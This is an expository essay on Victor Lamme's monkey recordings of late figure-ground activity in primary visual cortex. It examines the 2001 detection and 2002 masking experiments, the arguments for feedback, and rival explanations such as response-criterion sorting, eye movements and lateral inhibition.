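# Victor Lamme's monkey experiments on detection, masking and late activity in the primary visual cortex

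## The late figure-ground signal in V1, from 1995 to 2001

In the 1990s and early 2000s, the Amsterdam neuroscientist Victor Lamme and his colleagues recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys while the animals looked at textured patterns that contained a figure. V1 is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Its neurons fired more strongly to a piece of the figure than to a piece of the background, but the difference appeared only after a delay. In 2001 the group reported that this late difference disappeared when a monkey failed to report the figure, and in 2002 that it disappeared when a second image, flashed just after the first, made the figure invisible. They concluded that seeing depends on signals that return to V1 from higher visual areas, and Lamme later based a theory of consciousness on that idea.

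Lamme's interpretation of the results in both later papers assumes that the late signal in V1 marks the inside of a figure and that it depends on feedback from higher areas. Other researchers have challenged both assumptions.

### Feedforward and recurrent processing

A V1 neuron responds directly to only a small patch of the visual scene, called its receptive field. The patch is typically about one degree of visual angle across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and the neuron responds to something simple within it, such as a line at a particular tilt. Neurons in the visual areas beyond V1, called extrastriate areas, have larger receptive fields and respond to more complex things. *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds* (van Ham, Jeurissen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median receptive field size of 5.9 degrees in V4, an extrastriate area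 whose neurons respond to shape.

Signals from the eyes reach V1 through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and then pass to the extrastriate areas. This first upward passage is called feedforward processing. Recurrent processing is the exchange of signals among neurons within an area, through horizontal connections, and from higher areas back to lower ones, which is called feedback. These connections end in different layers of the cortex, a difference that experimenters can exploit. Zhu, Oh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow* that input from the thalamus arrives mainly in layer 4 of the six layers, while feedback and horizontal connections both end mostly in the layers above and below it.

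A patch one degree wide contains no information about whether the line inside it belongs to a square four degrees wide, so a V1 neuron whose firing depends on whether it does must be getting that information from outside its receptive field.

### The texture display

Lamme's display fills a screen with short line segments that all tilt the same way, except in a square patch where they tilt the other way. People see the patch at once as a square lying on a background, although it has no outline and is as bright as its surroundings. The experimenter wants to know whether a neuron responds differently to the square than to the background. Comparing its responses to the two regions would not answer this, because the neuron may prefer one tilt to the other.

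The solution is to keep the image in the receptive field constant and move the figure. Suppose a monkey keeps its eyes on a fixation point, so a neuron's receptive field stays at one spot on the screen. On some trials, that spot is in the middle of a square of left-tilted lines on a background of right-tilted lines. On other trials, the background lines tilt left, and the square, now made of right-tilted lines, is somewhere else. The receptive field contains left-tilted lines in both cases. Figure-ground modulation is the difference between the neuron's two responses. The firing rates below, in spikes per second, are invented for illustration.

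| Time after the display appears | Receptive field on the figure | Receptive field on the background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–70 ms | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 80–200 ms | 32 | 24 | 8 |

The early burst depends only on the lines, so it is the same in both conditions. The later difference of 8 spikes per second is the modulation. Repeating the comparison with every tilt reversed tests whether the difference arises only because the neuron responds more strongly to one pairing of tilts.

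### The recordings of 1995 to 1999

In *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, Lamme (1995) showed displays of this kind to awake monkeys that he had trained to make an eye movement to the figure. The figure differed from the background in line orientation in some displays and in the direction of random-dot motion in others. Almost every cell responded significantly more strongly to elements of the figure than to similar elements of the background. This enhancement began 30 to 40 ms after the neuron began to respond. Its strength was unrelated to the size of the neuron's receptive field or to its selectivity for orientation or direction.

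Lamme found the extra firing across the whole extent of the patch, and none once the receptive field lay outside it, even close to the boundary. This pattern was surprising because researchers already knew that V1 neurons respond to their surroundings near a border. A surround of similar lines suppresses a neuron's response more than a surround of lines at right angles does. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* describes this effect as a way of boosting regions where orientation changes. On its own, it should produce extra firing clustered around the border, on both sides. Lamme took the asymmetry between inside and outside as evidence against simple lateral inhibition (the mutual suppression of neighbouring neurons) and against any mechanism that only detects edges.

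*Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex* (1996), a follow-up in four monkeys, extended the result to figures that differed from their background in colour, luminance or disparity. Disparity is the small offset between the two eyes' images that gives an impression of depth. The modulation reached across figures 8 to 10 degrees in diameter. It also matched what observers perceive when the two eyes receive conflicting textures, so it is harder to attribute to any one physical feature of the display.

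In 1999 Lamme, Rodriguez and Spekreijse found that V1 neurons respond to such displays in stages. The neurons first distinguished the orientation of the individual texture elements, then the boundary between figure and background, and last the surface inside it. Later work has kept this order and refined the timing. As van Ham and colleagues describe it, activity before about 100 ms reflects the local features in the receptive field, activity from 100 to 120 ms reflects a first estimate of figure and ground from nearby context, and activity after 120 ms reflects the layout of the whole scene.

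*The Segmentation of Proto-Objects in the Monkey Primary Visual Cortex* (2019) demonstrates the last step. Monkeys had to tell an "n" shape from a "u" shape, each of which encloses a central region that looks like figure locally but is background. About 100 ms after onset, V1 activity rose for this region along with the rest of the shape. After about 115 ms, the central region's activity fell back to the level of the background. This drop occurred only in monkeys trained on the task, and its strength on a given trial predicted the monkey's choice.

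### Evidence that the signal depends on feedback

The delay first suggested feedback because a late signal has had time to travel up to extrastriate cortex and back. But slow horizontal connections within V1 would also produce a delay. *The Time Course of Segmentation and Cue-Selectivity in the Human Visual Cortex*, which found a similar order of events in people, calls the pattern "only suggestive of feedback", since that work had not established a functional link between the areas. Computer models can also generate figure-ground signals from feedforward inhibition alone, with feedback only strengthening them, as in *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode*. Evidence that the late signal depends on feedback therefore has to come from interfering with the brain.

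Lamme's group recorded from V1 through implanted electrodes while monkeys fixated textured displays, then repeated the recordings with the animals anaesthetised. *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998) reported that the anaesthetic abolished the figure-ground modulation but left the neurons' receptive-field tuning unaffected. The late signal therefore has a different mechanism from the tuning that produces the early activity.

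The 1998 experiment does not establish where the late signal originates, because the anaesthetic it used, isoflurane, acts on the whole brain. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* describes recordings from V4 in monkeys under fentanyl, a painkiller that, unlike isoflurane, left them conscious. Weak figure-ground modulation was present there from 79 ms. One explanation the paper offers for the contrast with the 1998 result is that isoflurane had cut off the feedback from V4 to V1. That would fit Lamme's account, but it is a conjecture, and the two experiments differed in both drug and brain area.

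Zhu and colleagues recently recorded from V1 in two anaesthetised macaques and looked for a related effect, border ownership, in which a neuron responds differently to the same edge depending on which side the object lies. They found it in 133 of 621 neurons (21 per cent), a proportion similar to that in earlier studies of awake monkeys. Anaesthesia evidently does not remove every influence from outside the receptive field. If border ownership depends on feedback, some feedback survives anaesthesia, and the 1998 result cannot serve as a general test for feedback. If it depends on horizontal connections, the new finding does not weaken the 1998 result. The effect grew with the flow of signals into layer 4 from the layers that receive feedback and horizontal input, which is compatible with either explanation.

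For a more direct test, Lamme's group removed much of a monkey's extrastriate cortex, and they reported in a 1997 conference abstract that late responses in V1 then shrank. Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, list ten removed areas (V3, V3a, V4, V4t, MT, MST, FST, PM, DP and 7a). They object that such a large ablation is hard to interpret. It damages a large part of the cerebral cortex and its blood supply, so nobody can be sure which processes it has disturbed, and the experimenter cannot restore the tissue to check that the signal returns.

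The objection is fair, but general damage to V1 would more likely have weakened the enhancement both inside the figure and at its boundary. *Proto-Object Based Saliency Model With Texture Detection Channel* summarises the lesion work as showing that only the enhancement inside the figure disappeared. This result also fits the 1999 sequence if the boundary signal arises within V1 or from V2, which is not listed among the removed areas, and the surface signal depends on higher areas. However, the surface signal comes later and may simply be more fragile. *Altered figure-ground perception in monkeys with an extra-striate lesion* (2007) also linked this kind of damage to a change in perception.

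Smaller interventions provide stronger evidence of feedback than the large lesion does. *Visual Corticocortical Inputs to Ferret Area 18* reviews experiments showing that feedback from MT, an extrastriate area that processes motion, changes how V1 neurons respond to stimuli around their receptive fields. Van Ham and colleagues cite two studies in which disturbing activity in higher visual areas weakened the figure-ground signal in V1. This is the kind of evidence the premise needs, and it makes feedback a much safer assumption now than when Lamme published the 2001 and 2002 papers.

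### The objection of Rossi, Desimone and Ungerleider

Rossi, Desimone and Ungerleider (2001) raised a more basic challenge in *Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex of macaques*. They centred texture figures on the receptive fields of V1 neurons, kept the elements of the figure identical across trials, and compared the responses with those to a uniform texture. A large figure made no difference for 98 of 102 neurons. Many neurons responded more strongly to a texture boundary, but only when it lay inside the receptive field or close to its edge. Neither lowering the contrast nor rewarding the animal for detecting the figure extended the effect to more distant boundaries. The results in V2 were broadly the same. They concluded that V1 neurons signal texture boundaries rather than figures.

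Macknik and Martinez-Conde credit Rossi and colleagues with showing that small, uncontrolled eye movements might explain why Lamme had found otherwise. A monkey fixating a point never holds its eyes perfectly still, and each movement shifts the receptive field. Suppose the invented neuron does not signal figures, but fires at 24 spikes per second to any texture and at 64 when a boundary crosses its receptive field. If eye movements put the receptive field on the figure's boundary for a fifth of the late period, the neuron's average rate in that period is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 64 = 32. On background trials the figure is too far away for its boundary to reach the receptive field, so the rate stays at 24. The difference is 8 spikes per second, the same as in the earlier table, even without a figure signal.

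The eye-movement explanation works only if the receptive field lies close enough to a boundary for small eye movements to reach it. In the middle of a figure 8 degrees wide, the boundary is 4 degrees from the centre of the receptive field, and monkeys' eye movements during fixation are usually much smaller. The explanation also predicts extra firing just outside the figure, where eye movements would carry the receptive field onto the boundary as often as they do from just inside, but the 1995 recordings showed none there. So the explanation never fitted Lamme's spatial data well, although eye movements could have inflated the signal near the border.

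Imaging of V1 has since shown directly how fixational eye movements affect the figure-ground signal. In *Figure-ground processing during fixational saccades in V1* (2014), two monkeys detected a contour in a noisy background while voltage-sensitive dyes made activity across the surface of V1 visible. The animals typically made one to three small eye movements during each presentation. After each one, the figure-ground signal moved to the part of V1 that now received the image of the contour. It started there before it had faded at the old place, and it developed faster than it had after the stimulus first appeared. An electrode at a fixed position would therefore record a signal that comes and goes, so the worry about eye movements as a source of error is justified. But the signal moved with the figure and formed again after each eye movement, which would not happen if the eye movements themselves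 had produced it. Slovin (2019), in *The effects of fixational eye movements on population responses in V1*, adds that each small movement brings a dip in V1 activity followed by a rise, so an experimenter who studies late activity needs to know when the eyes moved. However, a contour in noise is not a textured surface, and the imaging does not show what happens deep inside a figure.

The best evidence for this comes from the laboratory of Pieter Roelfsema, also in Amsterdam, who has often published with Lamme. In *Texture Segregation Causes Early Figure Enhancement and Later Ground Suppression*, Poort, Self and colleagues (2016) compared a figure with a uniform texture, as Rossi and colleagues had, and found the opposite. Activity in V1 and V4 rose early for the figure and later fell for the background. Lamme had compared figure with background, so his measure included both the rise and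 the fall. Comparing a figure with a uniform texture measures only the rise, and a smaller effect is easier to miss. This helps explain part of the disagreement, but not why 98 of the 102 neurons studied by Rossi and colleagues showed no effect.

Attention is another possible explanation. In *The role of attention in figure-ground segregation in areas V1 and V4*, Neumann, Roelfsema and colleagues (2012) had monkeys either make an eye movement to a texture figure or ignore it. Neurons detected the boundary early whether or not the animal attended. The filling-in of the region inside came later, and attention strengthened it. In *Attention enhances figure-ground segmentation signals in visual cortex*, Epstein, Olsson and colleagues (2026), including Lamme, used functional MRI in 27 people and found similarly that attention raised the response to the figure and lowered the response to the ground,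 though MRI is too slow to separate early from late activity. A monkey that paid little attention to the figures would therefore show little besides boundary signals, as Rossi and colleagues saw. But in their own control, the animal earned its reward by detecting the figure, and the neurons still showed no wider effect.

Van Ham and colleagues have run the strictest test so far. They pointed out that in nearly all earlier work the figure was smaller than the background, so the larger area of similar texture around a background location might have suppressed the response there without any figure-ground processing. They used regions of equal width, about 5 degrees, and made some look like figures by making them convex, closed or symmetric. They kept only V1 sites whose receptive fields were clear of the edges, analysed only periods when the monkeys were looking at the fixation point, and gave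 them a task in which figure and ground were irrelevant. V1 still responded more to figures, averaged over 111 sites in three animals. The effect was small and varied between the monkeys, and even with all the shape cues combined, only 26 per cent of the sites showed a significant difference.

These recordings show that eye movements did not create the signal. V1 activity distinguishes figure from ground even well away from any edge. The 1995 description of the effect in "almost every cell" looks too strong as a general statement, because the proportion of cells showing it falls to about a quarter when figure and ground match in size and the animal has no reason to attend to the figure. The null result of Rossi and colleagues still lacks a full explanation.

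The later recordings are consistent with a role for feedback but do not establish it. Poort and colleagues found the modulation strongest in the superficial and deep layers of V1 and weaker in layer 4, with changes in synaptic input to layers 1, 2 and 5. Feedback arrives in these three layers, but horizontal connections end in much the same ones. Van Ham and colleagues found the modulation stronger in V4 than in V1, as expected if V4 were its source, but this does not by itself show that V1 gets its signal from V4. The main evidence that feedback contributes is still that the V1 signal weakened in experiments that disturbed higher areas. How much horizontal connections within V1 add is still unknown.

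## The 2001 detection experiment: V1 activity when monkeys miss a figure

Monkeys, like people, sometimes fail to report something in plain view. Hans Supèr, Henk Spekreijse and Lamme used these failures to test whether the late V1 signal depends only on the figure on the screen or also on whether the animal perceives it. They published the experiment as *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001).

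### The task and the main result

At the start of each trial, the monkey looked at a fixation spot. A texture of line segments then appeared. In most trials it contained a textured figure at one of three places, and the monkey reported the figure by moving its eyes to it. The other trials were catch trials, with no figure, and the correct response was to keep looking at the spot until the texture disappeared. Lamme writes in *The Crack of Dawn* (2015) that 20 per cent of the trials were catch trials.

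Catch trials, in which the display contains no figure, let the monkey answer "no" by keeping still. If every display contained a figure, a monkey that saw nothing would still do best to guess a location. Because keeping still is sometimes correct, a monkey that keeps still when a figure is present is treating the display as empty. A reported figure is a hit, an unreported one is a miss, and an eye movement on a catch trial is a false alarm.

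The monkeys missed about 8 per cent of the figures. When they detected a figure, V1 showed the usual figure-ground modulation, but when they missed one, the modulation was, in Lamme's words, "fully absent". The responses differed only after about 100 ms from the texture's appearance.

The monkeys missed figures that were easy to see. *Two distinct modes* describes the misses as failures to detect salient stimuli, and *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership*, a later modelling paper, calls the 2001 texture a high-contrast stimulus. Lamme's explanation is that the interactions that produce the modulation sometimes fail to develop, for no external reason, and that the monkey then cannot see the figure.

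### Between sensation and decision

Supèr and his colleagues went further and placed the late activity between the purely sensory stages of processing and the stages that decide on a response or prepare a movement. The main result supports placing it after the purely sensory stages, because a purely sensory signal would depend only on the image, and the late signal differed between hits and misses even though both contained a figure.

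The second half needs more evidence, because a signal that belonged to the decision or the eye movement would also be present on hits and absent on misses. Perception can be separated from decision by varying the salience of the figures and, separately, the monkey's willingness to respond. Raising the proportion of catch trials lowers that willingness, since keeping still is then more often correct. Both kinds of signal should vary with salience, but only a decision signal should also vary with willingness to respond. The 2001 paper bases its claim on more than the comparison of hits and misses, and Fahrenfort and colleagues, in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, cite it among studies showing that conditions of this kind change how readily an observer reports a target.

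In a later study, *Correspondence of presaccadic activity in the monkey primary visual cortex*, the same group recorded from monkeys that had to delay their response to a figure. V1 activity rose about 100 ms before the eyes moved, most strongly at the location they were about to move to. In the 2001 task, the monkey moved its eyes to the figure on every hit and kept them still on every miss. If an eye movement began, say, 220 ms after the texture appeared, the rise before it would start at about 120 ms, in the middle of the late period. Some of the difference between hits and misses could therefore come from preparing the eye movement.

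Preparing an eye movement cannot produce the whole late signal, since van Ham and colleagues found a small late signal in monkeys that had no reason to look at the figure. But it could still account for a good part of the difference between hits and misses.

The group also found, in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex (V1) of the monkey* (2003), that the late activity was stronger when the monkey responded faster. This suggests that the signal varies in strength across detected figures rather than being either on or off, which would make it harder to interpret when the monkey misses a figure.

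### Hits, misses and the response criterion

Signal detection theory, the standard account of how observers make such reports, holds that an observer reports a figure when the internal evidence for one exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. This evidence varies at random from trial to trial, even when the display stays the same. A more cautious observer sets a higher criterion and so makes fewer false alarms but more misses. Two observers with the same evidence can therefore give different answers if their criteria differ.

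Suppose the monkey bases its report on the late V1 signal. The signal averages 0 on catch trials and 1 on figure trials, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the monkey reports a figure whenever the signal exceeds 0.7. The monkey would then report 62 per cent of the figures and make false alarms on 24 per cent of catch trials.

In this example the figure produces its usual signal on every figure trial, and only random variation separates hits from misses. Misses are by definition the trials on which that variation took the signal below 0.7, and the average signal on those trials is 0. An experimenter who sorted the trials by report would find clear modulation on hits and none on misses, and might conclude that the signal had failed to develop, when the sorting alone had produced the difference.

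Now suppose that the signal averages 2.5 on figure trials and the criterion is 1.645. The monkey reports 80 per cent of the figures and makes false alarms on 5 per cent of catch trials. The signal on missed trials averages about 1.1. Finding no modulation on this monkey's misses would be informative, because a graded signal of this kind would have left some.

In general, if the signal averages *m* on figure trials and the criterion is *c*, the average on misses is *m* − φ(*c* − *m*)/Φ(*c* − *m*), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The table gives this average for the two invented monkeys and for a monkey that misses 8 per cent of figures, as Lamme's did, at three possible false-alarm rates.

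| Hits | False alarms | Criterion | Average signal, all figure trials | Average signal, hits | Average signal, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 24% | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 92% | 5% | 1.645 | 3.05 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 92% | 20% | 0.84 | 2.25 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 92% | 33% | 0.44 | 1.85 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

How much the 2001 result proves therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. At 5 per cent, a graded signal would be more than a third as strong on misses as on hits, and its complete absence would be hard to explain by sorting. At 20 per cent, it would be only about a sixth as strong. Misses made up so few of the trials that their average is imprecise, and a signal that weak could easily be indistinguishable from zero. At 33 per cent, sorting would account for the whole effect.

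*The Crack of Dawn* gives no false-alarm rate. Lamme writes only that the monkeys did not move their eyes on catch trials, as they had learned to do. That suggests a low rate, which would favour the group's interpretation. But figures appeared on 80 per cent of trials, which gave the animals a reason to set a low criterion and respond often.

The model also favours the sorting explanation by assuming that the monkey's only evidence is the recorded V1 signal. If the decision also depends on other neurons, or on noise added after V1, the V1 signal predicts the report less closely. The V1 signals on missed trials are then a less extreme selection, and more of the modulation should remain. So if the modulation really was absent, and false alarms were rare, the simple graded account fails. A better description would be that the late signal develops normally on most trials and hardly at all on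 a few.

### Recent experiments on criterion placement

Fahrenfort and colleagues have tested the effect of sorting directly, in people. They began with simulations like the example above, and found that a more cautious criterion raises the average signal on both "seen" and "unseen" trials. Both averages rise because the trials that move from "seen" to "unseen" were the weakest of the seen trials and become the strongest of the unseen ones.

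They then analysed two experiments with displays very similar to Lamme's. People watched a rapid stream of line textures, and on 75 per cent of trials one texture contained a square of lines at right angles to the background. In the first experiment, 16 people pressed a button when they saw the square. In some blocks, a miss set off an unpleasant tone and cost them a little money, which encouraged a low criterion. In other blocks, false alarms were penalised in the same way, which encouraged a high one. Sensitivity, the ability to tell squares from empty textures, was d′ = 2.12 with the low criterion and 2.39 with the high one. The criterion changed much more than sensitivity did. On an equal-variance model, the reported averages correspond to roughly 91 per cent hits and 22 per cent false alarms with the low criterion, and 68 per cent hits and 3 per cent false alarms with the high one.

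The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) throughout. They trained a computer classifier to tell from this activity whether the texture had contained a square, and used its accuracy to measure how much information about the square the activity carried. On "unseen" trials, accuracy was higher when people had used the high criterion. The difference appeared in late activity, at 266 and 430 ms, but not at 137 ms. When the researchers analysed all the trials regardless of report, the criterion made no significant difference.

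One reviewer objected that sorting leaves unequal numbers of trials with and without a square, which could bias a classifier. But Fahrenfort and colleagues had trained the classifiers on unsorted trials and matched the trial numbers between the two criterion conditions. The results were much the same without the matching.

In the EEG experiment, the people with the low criterion had almost the same hit rate as Lamme's monkeys, and a similar proportion of their trials contained a figure, yet they made false alarms on about a fifth of the empty trials. A high hit rate therefore does not guarantee a low false-alarm rate. The criterion also affected late but not early activity, so the timing of the effect in the monkeys does not rule out a contribution from the criterion. However, the EEG results show that sorting can change the size of a late signal on unseen trials, not that it removed the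 signal in the monkeys, and scalp recordings are a much coarser measure than the firing of V1 neurons.

A second experiment tested whether better instructions would solve the problem. The researchers told 26 people to respond only according to what they experienced, using a four-point scale that ran from no experience of the square to a clear one. The penalties still shifted their criterion. Sandberg and Overgaard, who have written on the proper use of this scale, noted that the feedback and one of the instructions departed from normal practice, so the scale may do better under other conditions. Experimenters cannot give monkeys such instructions and have to shape the animals' criterion through training and reward.

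### V1 activity before the figure appears

The group later examined V1 activity before the texture appeared to find out why the monkey missed some figures. In *Internal state of monkey primary visual cortex (V1) predicts figure-ground perception* (2003), they reported that this activity was stronger, and more correlated between neurons, before figures the monkey then reported than before figures it missed. They concluded that the visual cortex has to be in a suitable state to detect a stimulus, and related the unsuitable state to the inattention or absent-mindedness in which people overlook things.

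This finding helps to explain how a monkey could miss such a salient figure. It fits the idea that there are two kinds of trial, and that when the cortex is in the wrong state, the signals that normally follow the early response do not develop. It also fits a graded account in which activity before the stimulus carries over into the evidence for a figure. Trials that start with low activity would then end below the criterion more often, so sorting trials by the monkey's report would show lower activity before the stimulus on missed trials.

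The 2003 finding also raises the possibility that a common cause, such as a lapse of attention, could weaken the late V1 signal and separately make the monkey less likely to respond. The late signal would then predict the monkey's report without enabling the monkey to see the figure. Neumann, Roelfsema and colleagues found that attention strengthens the late filling-in of a figure, which gives this explanation some support. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would have to change the late signal directly while keeping attention constant.

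### Whether an unreported figure is an unseen figure

A monkey that keeps still may have seen nothing, had an impression too faint to meet its criterion for responding, or seen the figure and failed to act on it. Lamme trusts the report because of evidence from monkeys with damage to V1 on one side of the brain, which impairs vision in the opposite half of the visual field. People with such damage sometimes have blindsight: they say they see nothing in the affected half, but they can point to a stimulus there when asked to guess. Lamme cites a 1995 study by Moore and colleagues in which monkeys with this damage responded to stimuli on both sides when every trial contained one. When the experimenters added catch trials, which had no stimulus, the monkeys responded only to stimuli in the unaffected half. So a task with catch trials seems to measure something closer to awareness than a task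 in which the animal must always choose.

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, tested this difference more carefully. They removed the left V1 in two macaques and used identical stimuli in two tasks. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared at one of two positions and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, some trials had no target, and the monkey had to keep still on those.

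In the affected half of the visual field, the monkeys chose the correct position on 93.8 and 92.4 per cent of forced-choice trials. Allowing for lucky guesses, Yoshida and Isa calculated that the animals had located the target on 87.6 and 84.8 per cent of trials. If they had used the same information in the yes-no task, they should have looked at the target about that often, but they did so on only 50.6 and 58.3 per cent of the trials with a target.

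Poor vision alone might cause such a gap, so Yoshida and Isa also showed very faint targets in the intact half. There the monkeys did about as well in the yes-no task as expected from their forced-choice scores. One scored 70.0 per cent against a predicted 66.6, and the other 83.9 against 82.4. They also varied the proportion of trials with a target to measure sensitivity separately from the criterion. Sensitivity in the affected half was still lower in the yes-no task than in forced choice, but with faint targets in the intact half it did not differ significantly between the two tasks.

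These results support Lamme's choice of task because a monkey could locate a target and still fail to report its presence. But they also show why a single miss is hard to interpret. Sensitivity in the yes-no task was above zero even in the affected half, so "no" did not mean that the animal had no information. The monkeys also adjusted their criterion to the proportion of targets, looking for a target more readily when targets were common. Yoshida and Isa describe the monkey's answer as "an economical decision to obtain juice reward", whereas a person's answer can be a report of experience.

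In the 2001 experiment, a monkey that missed a figure gave no location, so nobody knows whether it could have found the figure if forced to choose. The absence of late activity on misses is therefore linked more securely to the monkey's yes-no report than to a complete failure to process the figure. Going from that report to conscious seeing requires a further inference.

Lamme later set a stricter standard for unseen stimuli. In *The Crack of Dawn* he warns that a "shy" observer may answer "not seen" on most trials. For experiments with partly effective masks, he rejects selecting the trials on which the observer reported seeing nothing, because this ignores false alarms. The 2001 experiment used no mask but selected trials in the same way, yet in the same review he calls it perhaps the most direct demonstration of a relation between the modulation and consciousness. By his standard, a mask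 that reduces detection to chance gives better evidence that a stimulus is invisible, because an attentive observer who had seen it would have no reason not to report it.

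## The 2002 masking experiment and the dispute over its cause

In the 2001 experiment, Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme had to wait for the monkey to miss a figure. With a mask, the experimenter can decide when a figure will be invisible. In backward masking, a second image, the mask, follows a brief target within about a tenth of a second. People see the target poorly or not at all, although they see it easily when it appears alone. The time from the onset of the target to the onset of the mask is the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA). Experimenters can vary the target's visibility by changing the SOA, without changing the target itself.

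Because the mask arrives after the target, it must interfere with processing that the brain has not yet finished. Nakamura and Murakami (2021), in *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion*, conclude that awareness of a target takes time to develop. But masking alone does not show which process the mask disrupts. The mask's signals might inhibit neurons that are still responding to the target, or they might interrupt an exchange between V1 and higher areas.

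Much of the evidence against the interpretation by Lamme's group comes from metacontrast, in which the mask borders on the target without covering it. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* (2025) reports that the effect is strongest when the mask appears roughly 20 to 100 ms after the target, and that the target is easier to see at shorter and longer delays. Lamme's group used a pattern mask, which covers the target with another texture and usually hides it better the sooner it appears. The evidence from metacontrast may therefore not apply to their experiment.

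### The effect of the mask on V1

Earlier experiments had shown that a mask reduces responses in V1, but not which part of the response it reduces. In *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1*, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (2002) recorded from awake macaques that had to detect a textured figure on a background. A pattern mask followed the figure at various intervals. At the intervals that made the figure invisible, the figure-ground modulation disappeared, but the initial burst did not change. V1 had therefore registered the lines that made up the figure, but its later activity no longer distinguished them from the background.

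Supèr and Romeo (2012), in *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition*, describe the modulation as disappearing gradually. They also report a control from the 2002 experiment in which a uniform mask, without any texture, followed the figure. The monkeys could still see the figure, and the modulation persisted, although it was weak at very short SOAs. So cutting the display short did not abolish the signal unless the mask contained a pattern.

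The group avoided the selection problem of the 2001 experiment by comparing intervals instead of comparing reported with unreported figures. However, this meant that the images being compared also differed. On a masked trial, V1 responds to both the figure and the mask, and the two responses can overlap.

Bruce Bridgeman had earlier reported a similar pattern in monkey V1, where a mask suppressed late activity but not early activity. Macknik and Martinez-Conde give good reasons not to rely on that result. Bridgeman measured late activity from 70 ms after the onset of the mask, regardless of when the target had appeared, so the activity could have been a response to either stimulus. He also relied on an assistant to judge the monkey's eye movements by watching its face on a television screen.

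### The inference to interrupted feedback

Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse argued from their result to feedback in three steps:

1. The mask removes the figure-ground modulation and leaves the initial burst intact.
2. The modulation depends on feedback from extrastriate areas, as the anaesthesia and lesion experiments suggested.
3. The mask therefore interrupts the recurrent interactions between V1 and those areas.

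The 2002 experiment measured only the mask's effect on the late modulation. The evidence that this modulation depends on feedback comes from other experiments, and the claim that the mask interrupts feedback is an inference about signals that nobody recorded. Even if the modulation does depend on feedback, a mask could remove it without interrupting feedback, just as a loud noise can drown out a telephone call without cutting the line.

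In the illustrative figures used earlier, V1 starts to respond 40 ms after a display appears, and the modulation starts at 80 ms. A mask with an SOA of 40 ms would produce its own burst in V1 at 80 ms, just as the modulation should begin. With an SOA of 100 ms, the burst would come at 140 ms, after the modulation had developed for 60 ms. Interrupted feedback would explain why masking is strongest at short SOAs, but so would inhibition within V1, or a response to the mask strong enough to hide a small difference in firing. The uniform mask counts against this last explanation only if it drove the recorded neurons about as strongly as the pattern did, which is unlikely for neurons that respond best to lines.

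The mask may also act before any feedback begins. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* cites recordings by Kondo and Komatsu (2000) in which a mask reduced the responses of monkey V4 neurons to the target. If V4 responds less to a masked figure, it will send weaker signals back to V1 even though the return path works normally.

The survival of the early burst also does not show that the mask removed only feedback. Arall, Romeo and Supèr (2012) note in *Role of Feedforward and Feedback Projections in Figure-Ground Responses* that feedback fibres conduct as fast as feedforward ones, and that feedback appears to influence even the early part of the V1 response.

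### After-discharges and lateral inhibition

Macknik and Martinez-Conde agree with Lamme that backward masking suppresses late activity in V1, but they disagree about what that activity is. Many visual neurons fire one burst when a stimulus appears and another, called the after-discharge, when it disappears. Macknik and Martinez-Conde argue that the late responses are after-discharges and that the mask suppresses them through lateral inhibition, with no need for feedback.

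Their main evidence comes from experiments by Macknik and Livingstone that varied the duration of both target and mask. In one, 25 people judged which of two targets was longer. If the mask interrupted a process that began when the target appeared, masking should have been strongest at a fixed SOA. Instead, the best SOA varied widely with the durations. The time from the end of the target to the end of the mask, called the stimulus termination asynchrony (STA), predicted the peak much better. Masking was strongest at an STA of about 100 ms, give or take 20. The two measures are related by

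STA = SOA + mask duration − target duration.

With a 100 ms mask, an STA of 100 ms corresponds to an SOA of 100 ms for a 100 ms target and 500 ms for a 500 ms target. In V1 recordings from an anaesthetised monkey, the mask specifically suppressed the after-discharge in both conditions.

Macknik and Martinez-Conde conclude that these results rule out Lamme's explanation, because feedback triggered by the target's onset should return after a fixed delay, however long the target stays on the screen. They also point out that Lamme's group never varied the target's duration, a test that would have shown whether the late response followed the target's onset or its end.

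The Amsterdam group had proposed the reverse, that feedback caused Macknik and Livingstone's after-discharges. Macknik and Martinez-Conde reply that the higher areas would then have to predict when the stimulus would end. This is a strong objection to the idea that feedback from the stimulus's onset causes after-discharges, but a weaker one to feedback in general, because the end of a stimulus can also trigger signals that travel to higher areas and back.

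However, the after-discharge account has a serious problem explaining figure-ground modulation, which appears while the display is still on the screen. Arall and colleagues describe an experiment by Zipser and others in which a monkey first saw a uniform texture, and the V1 neuron's initial burst settled to a steady rate. The experimenters then changed only the lines outside the receptive field, so that the lines inside it became part of a figure. The neuron's firing rose 80 to 100 ms later. The lines inside the receptive field had stayed on the screen, so the rise cannot be an after-discharge to them.

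An after-discharge of equal size on figure and background trials would also cancel out of the modulation. It could contribute only if the surrounding texture made it larger on figure trials. This is possible with a brief masked display, where the response to the target's end would fall in the late period, but the after-discharge would then add to a signal that exists without it.

Macknik and Martinez-Conde are probably wrong that Lamme's late signal is an after-discharge. They could still be right that the mask removes it by lateral inhibition, which can suppress a figure signal as well as an after-discharge.

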